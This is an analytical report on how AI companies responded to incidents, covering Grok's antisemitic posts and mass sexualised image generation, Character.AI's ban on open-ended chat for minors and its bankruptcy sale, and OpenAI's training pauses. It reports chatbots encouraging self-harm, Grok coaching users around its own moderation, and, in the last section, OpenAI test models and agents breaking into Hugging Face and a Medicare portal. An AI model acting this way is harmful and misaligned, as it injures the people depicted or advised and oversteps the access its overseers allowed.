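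OpenAI had a reasonable case for restoring GPT-4o. If people relied on it for comfort, removing it overnight may have hurt some of them, and Lai recommends that companies offer archives or optional access to older models when they replace one. A careful company might therefore have restored it too, but would probably have set an end date at once and had the router running from the first day. OpenAI announced the router about three weeks later and the end date after more than five months. It also restored the model only for paying users, although free users had lost the same companion and a subscription did not make GPT-4o any safer.

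The February retirement restored some of OpenAI's credibility, because the company did not give way even though posting under the hashtag peaked around that time. But by then it had far less to lose, since few people still used the model and its successors had become friendlier. A sceptic could conclude that whether OpenAI brings a model back depends on how many paying customers want it, so demand from subscribers would help predict whether its next withdrawal will last.

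Some of the plaintiffs are seeking measures that would not depend on OpenAI's own decisions. Irwin wants a court order as well as damages. In the Nelson case, Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* includes a statement calling for a compulsory pause of ChatGPT Health, a newer product, until testing and independent oversight had shown it to be safe. Such a pause would not be evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but subscribers could not end it by complaining.

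## The restrictions on Grok, 2025 and 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok after two public failures but never took it out of use altogether. In July 2025 it stopped Grok from replying to posts on X, Musk's social network, after the bot had praised Hitler. In January 2026 it limited Grok's image tools in several steps, after users had made millions of sexualised pictures, many of them of real people and some of children. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for its paying users. xAI's first step in January was to let only its paying users keep the image tools on X.

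### Sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that affected how Grok's account on X read users' posts. Over the next 16 hours the account praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI wrote that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI froze the account on the evening of 8 July, but people could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

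xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The lines it blamed told Grok to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When that post was extremist, Grok tended to agree with it. xAI deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt. It had already removed another line from the prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

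In the apology, xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the language model itself, according to NDTV's *We deeply apologise*. But Musk wrote the same day that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said a later model should do better. Both statements may be partly true, since the old instructions could have triggered the posts and the model's training could have made that easier. If so, deleting the instructions left part of the cause in place. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had said that a real fix would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt changes were only "Band-Aids", according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

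xAI froze the account before any regulator is known to have demanded it. The European Commission did not ask X about the posts until 19 September, according to IT-Online. But the freeze cost xAI very little, because private chats continued and it launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. As with Tay, which also ran for about 16 hours, a careless company would have done the same.

xAI had also made promises after an earlier failure. In May 2025 Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" into unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an employee's unauthorised change. It then promised to monitor Grok constantly, prevent such changes and publish the system prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Less than two months later, the monitoring did not stop the antisemitic posts for most of a day. Publishing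 the prompt would probably not have helped either, if the instructions at fault were in a separate piece of old code. The people Grok had insulted received an apology and the removal of the posts.

### Three million pictures in eleven days

In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Anyone could now have Grok alter a photograph from a stranger's post on X and publish the result there. Many users asked for sexualised versions of photographs of women, and some used photographs of children. Musk joined in at first by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

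The most cited estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Using AI software to help, they classed 12,995 of these images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They judged that 101 showed children. From these counts, CCDH estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 of children.

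Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million figure. The smaller figure is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the software could move it further. CCDH also counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear, with or without the person's consent, so the 3 million probably includes many that nobody minded. The New York Times, which looked only at images of women over nine days, arrived at 1.8 million.

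Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the posts contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These three studies measured different things, but by any of them, far more people were affected than in the cases of Tay, Luda or Gemini.

### Selling access to the image tools

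On 5 January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X to explain itself by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On the day of the deadline, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. The Associated Press story that OPB carried describes this limit as a response to bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, but the limit came first:

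| Date in January 2026 | Official step | Company's step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom demands an explanation | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline | Image generation on X for subscribers only |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | | No more edits that put real people in revealing clothing; further blocks by country |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

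All the company's steps therefore came after official pressure had begun, though no regulator had ordered any of them.

The subscriber limit had some merit. It probably reduced the number of pictures, since most users don't pay. It also made culprits easier to trace, because subscribers have given the company payment details. X could impose the limit at once, while a filter that recognises abusive requests takes longer to build and test.

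Restricting the image tool to subscribers changed only who could ask for a picture. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the tool still needs a way to determine which edits to allow. The limit did not protect a woman whose photograph was on X from subscribers who wanted to abuse it, and it gave people a new reason to subscribe. In a November 2026 lawsuit, Virginia argued that the limit did not stop the images but "simply made that generation profitable".

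This makes the subscriber limit an odd kind of signal. It may have cost less than nothing, since new subscriptions could bring in more than xAI lost in free use. A careless company would have had a reason to impose it even if nobody had been impressed. A careful company would have had little reason to choose it over switching the tools off. Suppose that 5% of careful companies would respond to such an incident by charging for the tool, and 30% of careless ones. An observer who had given xAI a 0.3 chance of being careful should then lower it to

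(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.30) = 0.015 / 0.225 ≈ 0.07.

The percentages are invented, but the probability falls whenever a careless company is more likely than a careful one to take the step.

xAI could also have paused the tools. It had frozen Grok's account within a day in July, and the same step in January would have stopped new pictures from appearing in Grok's replies. Google had switched off all of Gemini's images of people for six months over pictures that were mostly offensive or absurd. A pause would have cost xAI more in January than in July, because Grok's user base had "exploded overnight" in December as people discovered what it could do, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). That is why the decision not to pause is informative. xAI kept the tools running when stopping them would have been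 expensive and the people in the pictures were paying for the delay.

### The wider blocks of 14 January

Five days after the subscriber limit, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. xAI also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok AI's Creation of Child Sexual* (2026). The same day, Musk wrote that Grok was still supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films in the United States, and that the rules would vary with local law.

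These blocks targeted the abusive requests themselves and restricted what paying customers could do, so they are better evidence of care than the subscriber limit. But they came two days after Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and after two countries had blocked Grok, so even a careless company might well have introduced them.

Blocking by country is a weak protection because the harm falls on the person in the picture, while the block presumably depends on where the user is. British law doesn't protect a woman in London if someone makes the picture in a country that permits it, although she will see it on the same network. The blocks also suggest that xAI could have refused many of these requests from the start, since it announced a ban for everyone 16 days after the start of the period that CCDH studied.

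*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. Virginia alleges that the published system prompt contained the instruction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. The steps that xAI announced in January limited access and blocked certain requests, but none is known to have changed the image model's weights. The model could therefore still produce the restricted images for anyone whose request got through.

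### Retests from January to November

Almost at once, there were reports that the standalone Grok app could still produce images that undressed real people after X restricted Grok on its own network on 14 January. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* that several independent tests had found the same gap. A user who could not get a picture from Grok on X could therefore sometimes get it from the app and post it on X.

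Reuters retested Grok in February, after the new curbs. Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user warned that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal. This is a more serious failure than a missed filter on clothing, because software often can't determine whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an edit, but here the user had supplied that information.

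WIRED found in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones the reporters had shown it. Hosting old images is a different fault from generating new ones, so the finding is stronger evidence about xAI's cleanup than about its blocks on generating such images.

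Investigators for Virginia's attorney general tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November. They found its moderation inconsistent and said the chatbot would even advise users on how to get past it. Virginia had an interest in finding failures because it was preparing a case against the company, and reporters have a similar interest. These tests also don't measure how many pictures Grok now makes in total, and the blocks may have greatly reduced that number. But several groups ran tests over ten months, and each found the promised protection incomplete.

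Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of Grok on X for February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices controlled by Ofcom. The audit could provide a better measurement, but Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

### Whose fault the company says it was

In January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He argued that Grok makes pictures only when users request them, and that if someone manipulates it into producing something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately. He also accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). By then the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had said that Grok produced sexualised images of children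 as well as adults.

In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). By November it was suing at least two people. On 23 November X's safety team said that people who tried to make such material had deliberately violated the terms of service and worked to get around the safeguards.

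Users who made these pictures are to blame for them, and some worked hard to defeat the filters. But that is a much weaker defence of xAI for the first weeks, when a short request was enough. xAI had also promoted a "spicy mode", and Branch recalls that Musk invited users in February 2025 to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post". A company that advertises how few limits its product has should expect people to test them.

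### Regulators and states

Nearly eleven months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had reached no decision on Grok. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), describes one result largely unrelated to the scandal. Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could access some age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the site.

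Ofcom can investigate X, but the Online Safety Act does not let it investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Testers found some of the clearest gaps in restrictions in the standalone version. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

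The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network, as the Digital Services Act requires, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches, two years after opening that investigation. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week that Vergnolle's article was published. In the article, Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old one.

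Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the start of the scandal. They could act this quickly because they left discussion of its safeguards until after the block, whereas Ofcom and the Commission must gather evidence and hear the company before they decide. Both countries restored access within weeks, after X promised further measures. While in place, the blocks protected people from users inside the two countries, but users elsewhere could still use Grok on photographs of Indonesians and Malaysians.

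In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images of minors. Arizona also opened an investigation. The federal government, xAI's largest public-sector customer, did not at first drop the company. Branch complained that federal agencies continued to use Grok and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans to bring it into the Pentagon's networks.

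Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, on 23 November 2026. The defendants include SpaceX, which bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, partly through the January assurances. If a court agrees, announcing a restriction that doesn't work could cost a company more than announcing none. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon's law allows up to $25,000, and Popular AI notes that the state has asked the court to count every misleading statement or omission separately. Both states also want the companies to give up unlawful profits, which could include some of the income from the subscriber limit.

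### What the victims obtained

Victims have so far won mainly procedural rulings. By November SpaceX faced more than a dozen suits from people who say Grok produced sexual images of them as adults or minors. xAI wanted one group of women to reveal their names, but in July a federal judge in California let them sue under pseudonyms because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September a judge refused to pause the women's proposed class action or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. No court appears to have awarded any victim compensation as of December 2026.

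Another proposed class action includes a girl who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from one childhood photograph, and that the images then spread online. She and the other plaintiffs report severe distress and continuing anxiety, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). They are also suing Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, alleging that it weakened its safeguards after users complained. A further suit alleges that xAI reuses abusive images made by Grok as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, deleting an image from X would not remove what the model had learned from it.

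In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images that users made of her. The company has replied that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. If a court accepted this, people like her would have no privacy claim over such images.

Most victims first needed the pictures to disappear. On 15 January, a day after the wider blocks, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X. According to the states' lawsuits, many images that X had removed remained accessible through separate web addresses. X was unusually well placed to do better because it ran the network on which Grok had published the pictures in its replies. It could have hidden all of those replies while it checked them, and restored the harmless ones later. That would have inconvenienced users who had asked Grok for harmless pictures, but no victim would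 have had to find and report her own pictures.

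## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters, its main offering to them. Unlike xAI, it did not let people pay to get around the restriction. No regulator or court appears to have ordered the change. Less than a year later, the company was bankrupt and trying to sell its users' conversations.

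### What the teenagers lost

Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with their own personalities and publish them for other people to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). People role-play with these characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the service was extremely popular with children from its earliest days and that the company claimed it was safe from the age of 13.

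For teenagers, Character.AI replaced open-ended chat, in which the user can write anything and the character keeps answering, with tools for making videos, stories and streams with characters. Teenagers could also still generate images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. They could no longer get replies from characters, including those they had talked to for months.

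### A year of smaller changes

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Two families in Texas also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

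On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also describes a link to a suicide prevention line when a chat touched on self-harm, a reminder after an hour of talking, and planned controls that would show parents which characters their children used most.

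These measures still allowed long conversations, and the filters often failed. Shortly after Garcia's suit, reporters at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. One, called "Angel to Dead", discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis hotline. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. It kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Character.AI later removed it and several others that the Bureau had flagged.

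Later that month the company stopped relying on filters for minors. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the danger lies in the long relationship with a character, a better filter won't remove it, so ending the conversations came closer to addressing the alleged cause than the company's earlier measures. The ban restricted who could use the models without changing the models themselves. Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned none of the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had just learned something about the effect on teenagers or had known it for some time.

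The company phased the chats out over four weeks, starting with a limit of two hours a day. That was more warning than OpenAI gave most GPT-4o users in August 2025. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who depended on a character. She also objected that the features that created this dependence would remain for adults.

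### What the ban cost

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom reported being minors, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). The ban therefore affected up to two million self-reported minors, plus an unknown number of minors who had not given their real age.

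Later financial figures suggest that losing them may not have cost the company any money, at least at first. The next chief executive, Colin Adams, described the finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays these amounts from 404 Media's reporting on it:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
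| Computing, January to August 2026 (average) | $7.0 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Suppose that minors brought in a tenth of the revenue and used a tenth of the computing. Using peak revenue and the 2025 cost of computing, the ban would have changed the company's monthly result by

(0.1 × $10 million) − (0.1 × $5.3 million) = $0.47 million,

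which is a gain. For the ban to have lost money, minors would have had to bring in almost twice as much revenue as other users for the same amount of computing. That seems unlikely for teenagers using a mostly free app, though the videos and stories that replaced the chats also cost something to run.

The larger loss was probably to the company's prospects. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, a price its revenue could justify only with a great deal of growth. Teenagers who left because of the ban may not return when they turn 18. The company had also begun showing advertisements in mid-2025, and EMARKETER noted that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach a young audience with high spending potential.

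No usage or revenue figures from just before and after the ban appear to be public, so any estimate of this loss is a guess. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) still reported more than 20 million monthly users in January 2026, but may have been repeating an older number.

### The pressure in October 2025

By the time of the ban, Character.AI had good reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned it and ten other companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children (Cole, 2025, *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*). In the same letter, they told the companies to "err on the side of child safety, always" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI, about how their chatbots affected children. On 28 October, the day before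 Character.AI announced the ban, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to restrict minors' use of AI companions.

Other companies faced most of the same pressure but did less. Meta, for instance, promised controls that would let parents block particular characters. Edwards called Character.AI's policy one of the most restrictive on any chatbot platform, and the company described it as more conservative than its peers' policies. If pressure alone explained the ban, other companies that received the letter might have done something similar.

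But Character.AI was more exposed than they were. It was already defending a suit over a child's death, had no large business besides its characters, and was losing money every month. Each further month of chats with teenagers could lead to another lawsuit and may not have made a profit. Even a careless company in that position could easily have decided to end the chats.

The ban would have been much better evidence of the company's care if it had come a year earlier. When Garcia sued, the company could have suspended open-ended chat for minors while it investigated, and few people expected it to go that far. Instead it tried filters, reminders and parental controls while other families' complaints and reporters' findings accumulated. By October 2025, when the ban meant giving up millions of users, either a careful or a careless company might have done the same.

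### How the company checked ages

A careless company could announce this ban and get credit for protecting children, but enforce it so loosely that teenagers who lied about their age could keep chatting. The age check is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than the announcement.

Character.AI said it would check users' ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona, an identity verification service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. At first it estimated age partly from the kinds of characters a person chose. This can catch a 14-year-old who entered a false date of birth, but it may miss one who prefers characters that adults choose, and it may wrongly flag an adult who likes cartoon heroes.

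The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says that open-ended chat ended for under-18s on 25 November 2025. Whether it ended for minors who had lied about their age is much less clear. According to a guide from Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, the app does not verify ages and users can easily enter a false one. But the guide also describes the company as still working on the ban, so it may be out of date. The Bureau's test with the Epstein character predates the ban, and nobody appears to have published a dated test since then in which adults posed as children. Garcia doubted from the start that the age checks would work, while Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, praised the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

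*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes California's attorney general as saying that more than 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors in November 2026. That is about a tenth, close to the share of users who had reported being minors before the ban. This is weak evidence that the new checks didn't expose a great many children posing as adults, which might have raised the share. However, the earlier figure covers monthly users and the later one covers accounts, many of which may be dormant, so the comparison can't show how well the checks worked.

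The ban also did not address harm that had already happened. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect. This was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Among other things, the state alleges that the company used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

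### Settlements and bankruptcy

Character.AI and Google settled with several families in January 2026, and the court dismissed Garcia's case in October after a settlement. The families may have received substantial compensation, but the terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much they received or whether the company agreed to change or delete anything. Jones points out that it is still unknown whether the company still has Setzer's chats and whether it trained its models on them.

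On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its debts and assets. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court application the next day, the company cited its high costs and its potential liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement".

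Neither that application nor the published accounts of Adams's declaration mention the ban. "Regulatory engagement" could include it, and losing teenage users may have made it harder for the company to attract new investment. But the company was already losing money before the ban. In 2024, when minors could still chat freely, it spent more than two and a half times its best monthly revenue on computing alone. Adams wrote that it had struggled with profitability "at all times". According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company said that legal costs had contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also emphasises that computing costs rise with every conversation.

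So the ban is unlikely to have been a main cause of the bankruptcy, and may even have delayed it slightly by reducing the number of conversations. The fall in computing costs from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show whether the ban had this effect, because Adams attributed the savings to cheaper chips and open-weight models.

Anyone with an unsettled claim is now in a worse position. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with claims over past injuries would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors, rather than from the buyer.

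### The sale of the chats

The assets for sale included users' conversations. According to the attorneys general, these include sexually explicit exchanges with children and adults, and discussions of self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Each chat came with the user's profile and internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. When testers from two consumer groups had tried one therapist character, it replied that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

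Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia told the court on 14 October that they might object to a sale. The company's standard sale contract then left out all nine conditions they had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app. The company disclosed only later that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid.

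On 20 November the coalition, now 42 attorneys general, objected. They argued that the buyer could use the chats as it liked, because the deal did not require it to follow the existing privacy policy or delete a user's data on request. They asked the judge, Brendan Shannon, to exclude the most sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing cases such as Everalbum, in which the Federal Trade Commission made a company destroy its models. An independent privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, had joined the case on 18 November.

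Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said adults' chat histories would transfer so they could keep using the app, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

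The exclusion of minors' data is an improvement, and the states' objection probably contributed to it. But it depends on the same age checks as the ban. If a 14-year-old registered as an adult and the company never noticed, her chats will go to the buyer. The company also did not say what would happen to chats written by children who have since turned 18, or whether it would delete the data it is holding back. The sale includes the AI models, which the company has acknowledged it trains on users' conversations. According to the states, the company told the buyer that it had records of the sources of each model's training data, so the court could at least find out which models were trained on children's chats.

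By the time of the auction, the people who had made promises to users no longer controlled whether the company kept them. Anand had announced the ban, Adams was running the company a year later, and an investment firm may soon decide who can chat. This is an extreme form of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Even if Anand was sincere in 2025, that does not bind a buyer who may want teenagers back. Smirks and Pangs has committed to "high safety and privacy standards", but no public term of the sale appears to require it to keep the ban.

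According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the company's privacy promises would end when the original deal closed unless Judge Shannon wrote duties to users into his order. Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. If his order includes the states' conditions, users will be able to rely on it instead of the new owner's goodwill.

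## OpenAI's pauses and shelved model after the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Character.AI had taken a function away from its users, but OpenAI mostly stopped work that its customers never saw. It paused some training twice, delayed one model, GPT-6 Astra, and decided not to release the next, GPT-6.1 Astra. It does not appear to have taken any released product offline. The public learned of several of these events weeks after they happened:

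| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach an Australian Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | July | 16 July (OpenAI's part on 21 July) |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | After the breach | 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks new controls | 7 August | 7 August |
| OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 28 August | 1 September |
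| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses training again | About 20 September | 25 or 26 September |
| OpenAI decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | By November |

### From the breach to the disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own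 models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable prototype.

This admission is weak evidence that OpenAI was careful. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the intrusion when OpenAI's staff contacted it, so even a careless company would have seen the risk in staying silent.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. The company had never planned to release that model, so it gave up little, and it could bring the model back because it had kept the weights. It apparently left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its public products, and it later argued that those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, the fault lay mainly in how the company tested its models, and withdrawing Sol from customers would not have fixed it.

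OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, agreed to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. OpenAI promised its own technical report as well. It had given no date for the report by 24 July (Fortune, 2026) and published it about a month later.

### Two weeks without some of the training

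On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and monitor more of its training. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

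Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI both set this condition and judged when it had met it, without the independent reviewer that O'Brien and colleagues' strictest option requires.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the pause. Monitoring may be the longest-lasting expense. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks, so $10 million of monitored activity would need another $2 million of monitoring. In Quek's terms, this is an instalment cost, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if OpenAI stopped the monitoring.

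The pause could also have weakened OpenAI's position against competitors. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that when OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to go public. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI therefore lost less ground than it had seemed to. But it may not have known about Anthropic's pause when it began its own, and only the loss it expected at that time is evidence of its intentions.

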